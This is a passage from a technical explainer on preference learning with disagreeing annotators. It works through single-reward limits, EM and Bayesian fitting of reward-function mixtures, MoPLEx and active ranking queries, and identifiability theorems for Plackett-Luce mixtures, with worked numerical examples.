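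The impossibility also weakens if the learner knows more about the form of people's rewards. In the example with weights $+0.82$ and $-3$, when two responses differ by two units of detail, annotators choose the more detailed one 59% of the time, compared with 41% in the mirror-image population. A learner could use these wider comparisons to tell the populations apart if it knew that rewards were linear in the amount of detail and that choices followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Neither assumption is secure for real text. Choice rates alone also can't separate strength of feeling from consistency, since an annotator who is three times as careful produces the same answers as one who cares three times as much.

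### The error that more data cannot remove

The results so far concern the order of responses. *MiCRo* proves a related result about prediction. Its measure is the cross-entropy loss $\mathcal{L}$, which is the average log-likelihood per answer with the sign reversed. The theorem assumes $K$ groups, each with its own Bradley-Terry model, and requires every group to supply at least a share $\rho > 0$ of the answers on every prompt. Then for any single reward function $r$,

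$$\mathcal{L}(r) \;\geq\; 2 \rho K \, \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_k\big(\bar{p}_k(x)\big)\big] + H.$$

Here $\bar{p}_k(x)$ is the probability that a member of group $k$ chooses the first response, averaged over the pairs that the language model generates for prompt $x$. The variance is across groups, with each group weighted equally. $H$ is the loss of an ideal predictor that is given the group each answer came from. The right-hand side does not depend on $r$, so a larger reward model or more data cannot bring the loss below the bound.

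The proof uses the fact that a single reward function must make the same prediction for every group. Within each group, the extra loss is at least twice the squared difference between that prediction and the group's true choice probability. The mean squared difference across groups is at least the variance of their true probabilities. The minimum share $\rho$ ensures that no group is too small to matter.

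In the 70/30 example, with one-unit comparisons and the fuller response always listed first, the variance is 0.205 and the bound gives an unavoidable extra loss of at least 0.25. The actual extra loss is 0.44, because the best single reward has a loss of 0.63 and a predictor given the annotator's group has a loss of 0.19.

However, the theorem can be uninformative because of how it averages over pairs. If the language model generates both responses independently and they appear in random order, every group chooses the first response half the time on average, so the variance across groups is zero no matter how much they disagree. Computing the variance for each pair before averaging fixes this, and the same proof supports that version.

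More importantly, the benchmark in the theorem is a predictor that is given each annotator's identity. A mixture with exactly the right two components, but no record of which group an answer came from, does no better than the best single weight on one-unit comparisons: both predict 68.1% and have a loss of 0.63. The mixture does better only when the data include comparisons at several distances, and the gain is small. With equal numbers of one-unit and two-unit comparisons, its loss is about 0.005 per answer lower than that of the best single weight, whereas the loss of a predictor given the group is about 0.52 lower. A developer who looks only at how well a reward model predicts anonymous answers could easily miss that the population is divided.

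The experiments in *MiCRo*, which use labelling criteria in place of groups of people, fit this reading fairly well. Of the two datasets, HelpSteer2 has criteria such as helpfulness and verbosity, while each comparison in RPR follows a stated criterion such as clarity or humour. The table gives the share of test comparisons that each method predicted correctly, averaged over criteria.

| Test data and base model | Single reward | Mixture with fixed weights | Mixture with weights set by the stated criterion |
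|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, 3 billion parameters | 76.3% | 76.0% | 78.3% |
| RPR, 3 billion parameters | 65.9% | 78.4% | 82.2% |
| RPR, 8 billion parameters | 62.2% | 60.6% | 84.4% |

Only the mixture that was given the criterion did better than the single reward in every case. The fixed mixture did much better in one case and slightly worse in the other two. On RPR, the smaller single reward was right in 88% of comparisons about humour but only 33% of those about scientific rigour, so it had learned to score the less rigorous response higher. Such conflicts are more common than usual in the training data because the researchers removed pairs on which all the criteria agreed.

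### When one reward function is good enough

The Borda ordering can reasonably be defended as a compromise. Halpern and colleagues explain that it rewards broad acceptability, so it tends to favour a response that most people find decent over one that a narrow majority loves and the rest reject. Response B in the table of three is an example. Critics reply that it favours bland answers over distinctive ones, though whether that is a fault depends on the task.

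The defence assumes that nearly everyone ranks some response fairly high, but the running example has no such response. The two groups rank all responses in opposite orders, so the middle level of detail always has a Borda count of 0.50, and the pooled reward is highest for the fullest response, which the minority likes least. The small pooled weight does give the minority some protection. With $\tau = 1$ and a reference model that gives two responses equal probability, a weight of 0.76 makes the fuller one about twice as likely as the other, compared with 20 times for the majority's own reward. But if a developer divides $\tau$ by four, the pooled reward's ratio rises to 21 and the minority loses that protection.

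A second defence is that some questions need one answer for everybody. A company deciding whether its chatbot will explain how to pick a lock may not want the answer to depend on who is asking. Learning several reward functions wouldn't remove that decision, since someone would still have to combine them. This is a good argument for having a single rule, but a weaker one for using Borda count as the rule. The standard fit also settles by default what to estimate, which Liu and colleagues point out is a choice developers have to make. Their candidates include an average, a subgroup's reward, a personal reward and a robust aggregate.

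Small changes in data processing can change the result again. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers replace the individual votes on each pair with the majority verdict before fitting. This changes the aggregation rule to the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win. In the table of three, A then comes first instead of B. In the 70/30 example, with enough votes per pair, every recorded label favours the fuller response, so the minority's preference is lost from the data and the fitted weight grows without limit.

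The argument from necessity also doesn't apply to most of what a chatbot does. Two people who ask the same question in separate conversations can get answers of different lengths without either being worse off. When everyone has to get the same answer, the votes still have to come from the right people. The Pell Grant customers were mostly well off, so even a perfectly fair rule for combining their answers would have represented the wrong population.

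The strongest case for a single reward function is that annotators are often similar. If half of them have a weight of $+2$ and half have $+4$, one-unit comparisons give a pooled weight of 2.6, which ranks responses in the same order as both groups do. The pooled weight predicts that 99.5% of answers to two-unit comparisons will favour the fuller response, compared with a true figure of 99.1%. Knowing which group an annotator belongs to would reduce the loss on one-unit comparisons by only about 0.02, compared with 0.44 for the opposed groups.

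For this to hold, annotators must want the same things on the prompts that matter, though they can differ in how strongly they want them. High average agreement over a dataset doesn't show this. The college applicants might agree about nearly every response except those that mention the grant, and a reward model that predicted their choices well overall would still fail the poorer students on those responses.

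## How is a mixture of reward functions learned from rankings?

Someone fitting a mixture has to infer the reward functions and which one produced each answer together, because both are unknown at the start. If the data recorded which group each annotator belonged to, a developer could fit a separate reward function to each group. With known reward functions, the developer could instead use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that each one produced a given answer.

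### Several intentions behind recorded behaviour

Researchers first encountered this problem in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from recordings of behaviour instead of comparisons. In *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011) give the example of someone who drives carefully to the shop one day and rushes to a meeting the next. They sorted unlabelled recordings into clusters with expectation-maximisation (EM), a general method for fitting models with missing labels, and learned one reward function per cluster. The user had to choose the number of clusters in advance.

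Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, gave every demonstration its own reward function instead of grouping demonstrations into clusters. The reward functions are drawn from a shared population distribution that the learner also infers, so the estimate for a short demonstration also uses information from the others. In simulations with one 50-step demonstration per task, their method improved as the number of tasks grew, while a model with one reward function for all tasks slowly got worse.

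A year later, Choi and Kim, in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* (2012), kept the clusters but inferred how many there were. *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2012) used a similar idea to split a set of observations into smaller groups so that a simple reward function could explain each one. These groups are pieces of behaviour and need not correspond to different people.

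### Expectation-maximisation on ten rankings

EM alternates between two steps. Given some guess at the reward functions and mixing weights, the E-step computes the probability that component $m$ produced ranking $x_i$:

$$\gamma_{i,m} = \frac{\alpha_m P(x_i \mid r_m)}{\sum_{l=1}^{M} \alpha_l P(x_i \mid r_l)}.$$

The M-step then treats these probabilities as fractional labels. It sets each mixing weight to the average of $\gamma_{i,m}$ over the rankings and refits each reward function to all the data, weighting ranking $i$ by $\gamma_{i,m}$.

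Suppose ten annotators each rank three responses with detail levels 0, 1 and 2. The learner assumes two components and starts with weights of $+1$ and $-1$ and equal mixing weights. The Plackett-Luce formula gives the probabilities in this table.

| Ranking, best first | Annotators | Probability if w = +1 | Probability if w = −1 | Probability that component 1 produced it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 5 | 48.6% | 2.4% | 95% |
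| 1, 2, 0 | 1 | 21.6% | 2.9% | 88% |
| 1, 0, 2 | 1 | 2.9% | 21.6% | 12% |
| 0, 1, 2 | 3 | 2.4% | 48.6% | 5% |

The probabilities in the last column add up to 5.9 over the ten annotators, so component 1's new mixing weight is 59%. Its refitted weight on detail is $+1.90$, because the rankings assigned to it favour detail more consistently than a weight of $+1$ would predict. Component 2's weight moves to $-1.36$. With both weights further from zero, the next assignments are more certain, and refitting to them moves the weights further out again.

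| Round | Weight of component 1 | Weight of component 2 | Mixing weight of component 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | +1.00 | −1.00 | 50% |
| 1 | +1.90 | −1.36 | 59% |
| 2 | +2.35 | −1.75 | 59% |
| 3 | +2.41 | −1.87 | 60% |
| Convergence | +2.40 | −1.91 | 60% |

The log-likelihood at convergence is $-13.1$, compared with $-17.5$ for the best single weight, $+0.29$. Ten rankings are too few to estimate the strength of either preference precisely, but enough to separate the two directions.

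EM never lowers the likelihood from one round to the next, so it can't accept a worse fit on the way to a better one, and its result depends on where it starts. If both components start with the same weight, each ranking is equally probable under both. EM then refits both weights to $+0.29$, and further rounds change nothing. A slight difference between the starting weights is enough to escape that point, but EM can also get stuck at other points that are harder to escape.

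For example, suppose four annotators each make ten comparisons between responses that differ only in level of detail and ten between responses that differ only in humour. Two annotators pick the more detailed response nine times out of ten, and the other two pick it once. Within each of these pairs, one annotator picks the funnier response eight times and the other picks it twice. A developer fits a two-component mixture and assigns all of an annotator's answers to the same component. The best fit separates the annotators by their preference for detail. It has detail weights of about $\pm 2.2$, humour weights of zero and a log-likelihood of $-43.5$.

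But if the starting components differ only over humour, EM separates the annotators by humour instead. It stops at humour weights of about $\pm 1.4$ and detail weights of zero, with a log-likelihood of $-50.5$. By then each annotator's answers are about 4,000 times as probable under one component as under the other. A small change in the detail weights doesn't move any annotator to the other component, and the next round undoes the change.

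A single run of EM can end in a poor fit, so the usual precaution is to run it from many random starts and keep the fit with the highest likelihood. Choi and Kim tested EM on a simulated highway task with three reward functions. With a limit of three clusters, EM found only 2.2 on average, and acting on the learned reward function instead of the true one lost an average of 4.53 in value. With a limit of six, EM found 3.1 clusters and the loss fell to 0.89, presumably because spare clusters make it less likely that two reward functions share one. Their own method, which samples from a posterior, had a loss of about 0.35.

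### A posterior over whole mixtures

Myers and colleagues also sample from a posterior, but they learn from rankings and choose which rankings to ask for. Each component's reward is linear, $r_m(\xi) = w_m^{\top}\Phi(\xi)$, where $\xi$ is a trajectory (a recorded movement) and $\Phi(\xi)$ is a fixed list of its features. In LunarLander, a simple spacecraft simulation, there are eight features, such as path length and final distance from the landing pad. A two-component mixture therefore has 17 unknowns: 16 reward weights and one free mixing weight.

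The joint posterior over all the unknowns, $\Theta$, uses the Plackett-Luce mixture formula as its likelihood. Each reward weight has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1, which stops the weights from growing without limit when all the answers agree. The mixing weights have a uniform prior, so a 90/10 split starts out as plausible as an even one.

This posterior has no convenient formula, so Myers and colleagues sample from it with the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm. The algorithm starts with some $\Theta$ and repeatedly proposes a small random change to it. It accepts any change that raises the posterior density. If a change lowers the density to, say, 40% of its current value, it accepts the change with probability 40%. After enough steps, the algorithm visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability.

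A Markov chain that takes small steps can stay near one peak of a multimodal posterior for a long time. Myers and colleagues therefore run 100 chains of 200 steps and keep only the last state of each, which in their demonstration covered the peaks far more evenly than one long chain. They suggest either the maximum-likelihood parameters or the posterior mean as the final estimate. The mean is a poor choice because the priors treat the components alike and their numbering is arbitrary, so the exact posterior gives every component the same mean weights. Myers and colleagues use the maximum-likelihood estimate to measure error and train policies.

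### Choosing the next question

Each new question $Q$ is the set of trajectories with the highest information gain, which is the amount that the answer $X$ is expected to reveal about $\Theta$:

$$I(X; \Theta \mid Q) = H(X \mid Q) - \mathbb{E}_{\Theta}\big[H(X \mid Q, \Theta)\big].$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of unpredictability, and all probabilities are conditioned on earlier answers. The first term is high when the learner can't predict the answer. The second subtracts the unpredictability that would remain even if the learner knew $\Theta$, because people answer inconsistently. So a good question is one where the candidate mixtures make confident but conflicting predictions.

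Suppose a learner is evenly unsure whether the annotators are all indifferent to detail or form two equal groups that give it weights of $+3$ and $-3$. Comparisons of two responses split evenly in both cases, so they provide no information about which is true. Rankings of three responses are distributed differently in the two cases, and one such ranking provides 0.27 bits of the one bit needed to tell them apart.

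With 1,000 trajectories in the pool and six in each question, there are over a quadrillion possible questions, each with 720 possible answers. Myers and colleagues approximate the information gain from 100 posterior samples, simulating one ranking from each. They search for a good set of six by simulated annealing, which swaps one trajectory at a time and sometimes accepts a worse set early in the search. The method considers only the next question. They acknowledge that choosing questions this way can be much worse than following the best overall plan, although it usually works well in practice.

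### What the robot experiments found

Myers and colleagues compared one-component and two-component fits on 100 simulated pairs of experts, with reward weights and mixing weights drawn from the prior. Each pair answered 15 randomly chosen ranking questions, each with six trajectories. The error of the two-component fit fell with more answers. The median error of the one-component fit stayed roughly constant, and its mean error rose erratically because of pairs whose weights were far apart.

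This result is partly guaranteed by the choice of measure, which adds the squared distances from the learned weights to both experts' true weights. For a single weight vector, that sum can't fall below half the squared distance between the two experts' weights. The experiment confirms that one vector can't represent both experts, but it provides little evidence about how much worse a robot using one vector would behave.

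An appendix reports a similar comparison using rankings from real people. Its single-reward baseline adds up the features of each top-ranked trajectory and rescales the sum to length one. On LunarLander, the average log-likelihood of new rankings was $-8.23$ for this baseline and $-5.91$ for the mixture. On the banana-shelving task, the figures were $-5.21$ and $-4.70$, but the difference was not statistically significant.

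Guessing uniformly among all 720 orders would score $-6.58$ in natural logarithms. On LunarLander, the baseline therefore did worse than guessing, while the mixture gave the observed rankings about twice the probability that guessing would. A properly fitted single Plackett-Luce model would have been a fairer comparison, because the baseline ignores everything below first place.

The evidence on how to choose questions is more direct. In simulations with 75 pairs of experts, questions chosen by information gain led to a higher log-likelihood for new answers than random questions did in both tasks. Information gain also did better than volume removal, an older method that tends to select near-identical trajectories, which people can't rank reliably. Myers and colleagues then compared information gain with random questions in a study with people, using 15 questions from each method and 10 more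 random questions for evaluation.

| Task | Who answered | Approximate saving in data over random questions |
|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 75 simulated pairs | 35% |
| Banana on a shelf | 75 simulated pairs | 25% |
| LunarLander | 24 people | 35% |
| Banana on a shelf | 26 people in 13 pairs | 10% |

The two user studies had different sources of disagreement. In LunarLander, each question came with an instruction to value either soft landings or long flights, chosen with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 and hidden from the learner. In the banana task, a random draw decided which of two people answered each question, and each person followed their own preferences. Both studies report how well the learned mixture predicts further rankings, which doesn't show whether its components matched the two instructions or the two people.

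Better prediction led to better behaviour in simulation. Myers and colleagues trained a LunarLander controller on each of the 150 learned reward functions. Controllers whose reward functions were learned from informative questions earned significantly more true reward than those whose reward functions were learned from random questions. Myers and colleagues judged it infeasible and unsafe to train the physical robot this way.

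### MoPLEx: mixtures for language models

Posterior sampling is practical for 17 unknowns but not for a language-model reward, which has millions of parameters. *MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) returns to EM. Each component is a copy of one base model with its own adapter, a small set of additional trainable weights. As in DPO, the reward is the change in a response's log-probability, $r_m(x,y) = \tau \log\big(\pi_m(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$. The E-step and M-step are those described above, except that the M-step trains the adapters instead of refitting each component exactly.

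The new element is a way to lengthen the rankings, since short ones often cannot determine a mixture with several components. Before training, the base model writes further responses to each prompt, and Li and colleagues place them all below the responses that the annotator ranked. With $K$ ranked responses and a set $G$ of generated ones, the probability of a ranking under component $m$ is

$$\prod_{t=1}^{K} \frac{e^{r_m(y_t)}}{\sum_{l=t}^{K} e^{r_m(y_l)} + Z_m}, \qquad Z_m = \sum_{y \in G} e^{r_m(y)}.$$

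Every ranked response now ranks above the generated ones as well as the responses ranked below it. The paper justifies this placement by the low quality of the base model's output. Reward models trained on each criterion scored over 81% of the generated responses below the existing ones, and put none of them in the top two places.

When the assumption fails, the E-step can assign an answer to the wrong component. Suppose an annotator with a weight of $-3$ on detail compares responses with detail levels 1 and 2 and picks the less detailed one. If the base model generates a response with detail level 0, this annotator would probably like it best, but the procedure ranks it last. The recorded order is then 1, 2, 0, which has probability 4.7% under a weight of $+3$ and 0.01% under a weight of $-3$. With equal mixing weights, the E-step would assign the answer to the $+3$ component with probability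 above 99%.

More responses also take more computation. With 12 components and 26 responses per prompt, one pass needs 312 evaluations of the language model. MoPLEx evaluates only a few responses exactly, called anchors, and estimates the other scores by a linear approximation around them. Using six anchors reduces the number of evaluations to 72. The table in Li and colleagues' paper reports squared relative errors, which they describe as errors below 5%. For responses far from the anchor, the squared error is 4% to 5%, so a typical score is off by about a fifth. The approximation still ranked 75.0% of pairs correctly on one dataset, compared with 75.6% for exact computation.

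### The guarantee and its limits

Li and colleagues prove that a mixture of $k$ components is identifiable if each prompt has at least $k$ generated responses with distinct scores. Identifiability means that only one mixture fits unlimited data perfectly. EM may still not find that mixture, and the paper gives no convergence guarantee.

The proof also relies on how often every possible ranking of the enlarged set occurs, including rankings with a generated response at the top, but in training generated responses never come first. Annotators never see the generated responses, so where these are ranked carries no information about what annotators want. If two populations of annotators produce the same distribution of short rankings, the procedure produces the same distribution of long rankings for both. Adding responses may help by building in a useful assumption about quality, but it cannot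 reveal a difference between populations that was absent from their original rankings.

The proof also seems to have a gap. The theorem assumes that different generated responses have different scores within a component, but one step of the proof requires the same response to have different scores in different components.

### Results on two datasets

The experiments use a 0.6-billion-parameter model and two datasets. UltraFeedback ranks four responses per prompt on helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following and truthfulness, and Li and colleagues kept 3,612 training rankings from cases where these criteria disagree. They also took 12 profiles and 1,905 training comparisons from Persona, a dataset of pairwise comparisons attributed to demographic profiles. The competing mixture methods all use pairwise comparisons. MaxMin-RLHF and EM-DPO fit their mixtures with EM, while MiCRo instead pushes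 its mixing weights to be more equal. DPO and LiPO each learn a single reward, and LiPO trains on whole rankings. Clustering accuracy is the share of test answers assigned to the correct criterion or profile, using whichever matching of components to labels gives the highest accuracy.

| Method | UltraFeedback, clustering | UltraFeedback, ranking | Persona, clustering | Persona, ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
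| DPO | – | 58.2% | – | 57.7% |
| LiPO | – | 63.3% | – | 57.1% |
| MiCRo | 26.6% | 57.7% | 19.6% | 53.2% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 27.2% | 60.6% | 18.4% | 49.8% |
| EM-DPO | 26.9% | 59.3% | 18.3% | 49.6% |
| MoPLEx | 70.9% | 75.0% | 57.1% | 76.4% |

With four criteria, random assignment would be right 25% of the time, so the pairwise mixtures learned almost nothing about the clusters in UltraFeedback. The reason MoPLEx did so much better is less clear. Its ranking accuracy on UltraFeedback fell only to 70.7% when Li and colleagues removed the generated responses. It fell to 71.6% when they broke the rankings into pairs, which was still 11 points above the best competing pairwise mixture. Using a single component reduced accuracy more, to 65.5%.

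These figures support using several components. They are weaker evidence that longer rankings explain the lead over earlier mixtures, because removing either ingredient alone leaves most of that lead. No variant removes both, so differences in implementation could also explain part of it.

The ranking accuracies also need careful interpretation. According to the paper, the evaluation first infers which component a test ranking belongs to, then uses that component to predict the ranking. The formula for that inference uses the ranking itself. If the evaluation uses that formula, the accuracy measures how well some component fits a known ranking, which is easier than predicting the ranking of an annotator whose component is unknown.

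### How many components?

Adding a component never lowers the best attainable likelihood on the training data, so likelihood alone will favour more components. One common correction, the Bayesian information criterion, subtracts half the logarithm of the number of observations from the log-likelihood for each extra parameter. For the ten rankings in the EM example, this penalty is 1.15 per parameter. A second component adds two parameters, a reward weight and a mixing weight, so it raises the penalty by 2.3, but it also raises the log-likelihood by 4.4. A third would add another 2.3 to the penalty, while even a model that reproduced the observed frequencies exactly would raise the log-likelihood by only 1.4 more, so the criterion selects two components.

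Another way to choose the number of components is to compare how well different fits predict held-out answers, but the quality of these predictions can depend little on the number. Myers and colleagues report in an appendix that, in simulations with five true components, fits with five and seven components predicted best, and only the single-component fit was significantly worse. Three components would have been nearly good enough for prediction, but would have merged some of the reward functions. Their method of choosing questions still worked well with five components, although the identifiability theorem they rely on covers only two components for rankings of six items.

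Li and colleagues got a clearer indication of how many components to use on Persona. Ranking accuracy was 65.2% with four components, 69.6% with eight, 76.4% with twelve and 76.7% with sixteen, so it levelled off at twelve, the number of profiles in the data. In most datasets the number of groups isn't known, and the plateau may be less obvious when groups overlap or some are very small.

Choi and Kim infer the number of reward functions together with the functions themselves, using a Dirichlet process prior. The prior probability that a demonstration joins an existing cluster is proportional to that cluster's size, and the prior probability that it starts a new one is proportional to a constant $\alpha$ (here unrelated to the mixing weights). If nine demonstrations form clusters of six and three and $\alpha = 1$, the tenth has a 60% prior probability of joining the larger cluster, 30% of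 joining the smaller and 10% of starting a new one. The model then weights these probabilities by how well each reward function explains the demonstration. In the highway task with three true reward functions, this produced an average of 3.1 or 3.3 clusters, depending on the prior for the rewards.

A Dirichlet process replaces a fixed number of components with a prior that favours some numbers over others, but the developer still has to choose or estimate $\alpha$. There may also be no correct number of components. If annotators' weights spread smoothly around $+3$ and $-3$, two components describe the population well enough for a small dataset. With more data, differences within each group become detectable, and both held-out likelihood and a Dirichlet process will favour more components. The choice then depends on how much detail the developer can use.

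### Groups of people or labelling criteria

The mathematics is the same whatever the mixture components represent. In the LunarLander user study, they represent two instructions, and every participant could receive both. In the banana task, they represent two people, provided the two disagreed. In UltraFeedback, they represent criteria, so the mixing weights don't measure how many people care most about honesty.

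What the components represent depends partly on whether the developer assigns individual answers or whole annotators to them. If each answer is assigned separately, one annotator's answers can be spread over several components, which may represent criteria, moods or kinds of prompt. If all of an annotator's answers must share a component, the components are groups of people by construction. Even then, a fit with too few components can divide the same people in more than one stable way, as with the four annotators who differed over both detail and humour.

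Components can also specialise in certain kinds of prompt, and the Persona result gives some reason to suspect this. A comparison has only two possible outcomes, so if all 12 profiles were equally likely to have answered any given prompt, the best possible guess would name the right profile at most two times in twelve, or 17%. The reported accuracy of 57% is far higher, and small differences in how often the profiles appear can't explain this. The prompts or responses themselves must therefore contain information about the profile. A component could then score well by specialising in this way, while capturing little of what the people behind a profile prefer.

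After fitting, a developer who recorded which annotator gave each answer can check what the components represent. If one annotator's answers fall almost entirely in component 1 and another's almost entirely in component 2, the components appear to represent groups of people. If everyone's answers are split between the components in similar proportions, and the split follows the topic or the instructions, the components appear to represent contexts or criteria. The check requires several answers from each annotator, on prompts that the annotators share.

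## What data can reveal groups of annotators that nobody has labelled?

When the two groups in the running example are equally large, anonymous comparisons split 50/50, just as they would if nobody had a preference. This holds for responses any distance $d$ apart, because $\sigma(3d) + \sigma(-3d) = 1$, and it also holds for two equal groups with weights of $+1$ and $-1$. If a developer has only anonymous comparisons, no fitting method can tell these three populations apart, however many answers the developer collects.

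Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out how much ambiguity such data leave, without assuming the Bradley-Terry model. They code each answer to a question as $+1$ or $-1$ and define three quantities. The average answer is $\mu$. The variance between people in their own long-run average answers is $\tau$, which measures lasting disagreement. The share of answers that would have been "neither" if the form had allowed it is $\alpha$, and a forced choice turns these answers into coin flips. Anonymous comparisons determine $\mu$ and nothing else. Every combination with

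$$\alpha \leq 1 - |\mu|, \qquad \tau \leq 1 - \alpha - \mu^2$$

fits the same data. At $\mu = 0$ the possibilities include a population that answers at random ($\tau = \alpha = 0$), one with a permanent and total split ($\tau = 1$), and one in which everybody would have declined to choose ($\alpha = 1$). The running example has $\tau = 0.82$ for responses one unit apart.

### Rankings of three, or a second answer from the same person

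Rankings of three responses with detail levels 0, 1 and 2 separate the two equal groups from indifferent annotators. The order from most to least detailed and its reverse each make up about 45% of the groups' combined rankings, compared with 17% for indifferent annotators. The groups disagree about which extreme is best but agree that the middle response belongs in the middle, which a comparison of two responses cannot show. Asking annotators only for their favourite of the three also works, because the two groups pick the middle response 5% of the time, while indifferent annotators pick it 33% of the time.

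The other remedy is to record which answers came from the same person. As the retest example showed, members of the two groups give the same answer twice 91% of the time, compared with 50% for people with no preference. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the covariance between a person's two answers to the same question equals $\tau$. A "neither" option on the form reveals $\alpha$. Repeated questions alone do not, because without that option someone who would rather say "neither" gives the same answers as someone who guesses.

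The last column of this table gives the information gain from one annotator's data, out of a possible 1 bit, for a learner who initially considers either population equally likely to be the true one.

| Data from one annotator | Result to look for | Equal groups, +3 and −3 | No preference | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One comparison | Fuller response wins | 50% | 50% | 0 bits |
| Favourite of three | Middle response wins | 5% | 33% | 0.11 bits |
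| Two comparisons | Same direction twice | 91% | 50% | 0.16 bits |
| Ranking of three | Most to least detailed, or the reverse | 91% | 33% | 0.27 bits |
| Ten comparisons | At least nine in one direction | 92% | 2% | 0.83 bits |

### How many components anonymous rankings can identify

Telling two known populations apart is easier than recovering an unknown mixture. Suppose annotators rank three responses, X, Y and Z, and each likes Y as much as Z. An annotator with no preference would put X first a third of the time. In one population, 70% of annotators put X first 40% of the time and the other 30% put it first 80% of the time, so everyone prefers X. In a second population, 80% of annotators put X first 60% of the time and the other 20% put it first 20% of the time, so this minority likes X less than Y and Z.

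Under the Plackett-Luce model, both populations put X first in 52.0% of rankings, second in 29.3% and last in 18.7%. Even unlimited anonymous rankings of these three responses therefore cannot show whether a fifth of annotators dislike X.

The example uses a construction from *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (Zhao, Piech and Xia, 2016). In every component, the first response has its own score and all the others share a score, so only the first response's position in the ranking carries information. With $K$ responses there are $K$ possible positions, so with more than $K$ components, some weighted combination of the components' predictions must cancel out. Zhao and colleagues choose the components so that half the weights are positive and half are negative. Rescaling the weights in each half to sum to one, ignoring their signs, gives two mixtures that give every ranking the same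 probability.

They prove three results about mixtures of $M$ Plackett-Luce models when annotators rank all $K$ responses:

- If $M \geq (K+1)/2$, the mixture is not identifiable.
- If $M = 2$ and $K \geq 4$, the mixture is identifiable.
- If $K \geq 6$ and $M \leq \lfloor (K-2)/2 \rfloor!$, the mixture is generically identifiable.

| Responses ranked | Largest number of components that satisfies the factorial condition | Number of components from which some mixtures are unrecoverable |
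|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 8 | 6 | 5 |
| 10 | 24 | 6 |

For four responses, the factorial condition covers only the trivial case of one component, but the second result covers two components. The theorems do not settle the case of three components and six responses. Zhao and colleagues conjecture that such mixtures are identifiable.

Some mixtures of five or six components satisfy the factorial condition for rankings of eight items but are still unrecoverable, because the condition guarantees recovery only "generically", meaning that the exceptions have measure zero. If all the scores and mixing weights were drawn at random from a continuous distribution, the probability of hitting an exception would be zero. The equal groups with exactly opposite weights are this kind of exception for pairwise data, since a 51/49 split would no longer give 50% on every pair.

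A mixture that is identifiable in theory can still require a lot of data if it lies close to an exception. Adding a fourth response that everyone likes as much as Y and Z makes the two populations in the example distinguishable, but the frequency with which X appears in each position then differs between them by at most 1.5 percentage points. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate would need about 2,600 rankings to have an 80% chance of telling them apart.

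Zhao and colleagues apply their results to a study by Gormley and Murphy (2008), who fitted a mixture of four components to votes from an Irish election with five candidates and interpreted the components as voting blocs. A four-component mixture is not identifiable from rankings of five candidates, and the guarantee of generic identifiability requires at least six candidates. A different set of blocs might therefore fit the votes equally well.

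The factorial comes from splitting each ranking into parts. For example, eight responses can be divided into two sets of three and one pair. Within one component, the Plackett-Luce model makes the orders within these sets independent of each other, so one long ranking works like three separate answers from the same annotator. The proof can handle as many components as there are ways to order one of the larger sets, which is 3! = 6 for a set of three.

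### Larger pools and missing links

Annotators never rank every response a language model could produce. Myers and colleagues extend the factorial condition to a pool of items larger than any one ranking, provided that the learner can request rankings of any $K$ items from the pool. The learner then has to match the components found in one subset with those found in another. If two subsets share two items, it can match components by the reward gap between those items, because different components generically have different gaps.

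The theorem treats each item's score as a free parameter, whereas Myers and colleagues assume rewards that are linear in fixed features. Linear rewards can be a measure-zero subset of all possible rewards, so a generic guarantee for free scores does not automatically apply to them. This doesn't affect their main experiments, because two components are always identifiable from rankings of six items. It could matter with many components and few features.

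Short rankings can also hide which preferences go together. Li and colleagues give the example of two groups of equal size, one ranking four responses A, B, C, D and the other ranking them B, A, D, C. Rankings of any two or three of these responses would have the same frequencies if the groups' orders were instead A, B, D, C and B, A, C, D. Suppose that A and B differ in detail, while C and D differ in humour. Only a ranking of all four responses contains both disputed pairs, so shorter rankings cannot show whether the people who like detail also like humour.

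Li and colleagues tested the effect of ranking length with a 0.6-billion-parameter model and synthetic responses scored by two to four groups. With three or four groups, a mixture fitted to pairwise comparisons assigned answers to groups no better than random guessing, while one fitted to rankings longer than twice the number of groups recovered the groups. This agrees with the theory, but longer rankings may also have helped because they contain more information about which group produced them.

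If annotators never made errors, asking for their favourites would not solve the problem in the four-response example. The favourites from any menu, including all four responses, would have the same frequencies under both explanations. *Active Learning for Non-Parametric Choice Models* (2022) proves more generally that if a population contains two rankings that are indistinguishable in this way, no method can recover its set of types uniquely. Such pairs are likely even when the types are random.

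For Plackett-Luce annotators, however, favourites can be enough. Zhao and Xia (2019), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders*, prove that two components over at least four responses are identifiable from any of these kinds of anonymous data:

- rankings of four responses;
- each annotator's top three from the whole pool;
- top twos from the whole pool, together with pairwise comparisons;
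- favourites from menus of two, three and four.

The last item works because favourites from different menus contain information about rankings. If an annotator's favourite among B, C and D is B, then their ranking of A, B, C and D has either B first, or A first and B second. Subtracting B's win rate in the menu of four from its win rate in the menu of three therefore gives the frequency of "A first, B second". The result doesn't contradict the impossibility for error-free annotators, because Plackett-Luce annotators occasionally choose C or D over A, and these choices provide the information that error-free choices lack. If such choices are rare, collecting enough of them takes a lot of data.

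Zhao and Xia also prove that pairwise comparisons and rankings of three are not enough to identify every two-component mixture, however large the pool. Typical mixtures may still be recoverable from pairs. With ten responses, for example, there are 45 pairwise choice rates, each giving an equation, and a two-component mixture has only 19 unknowns.

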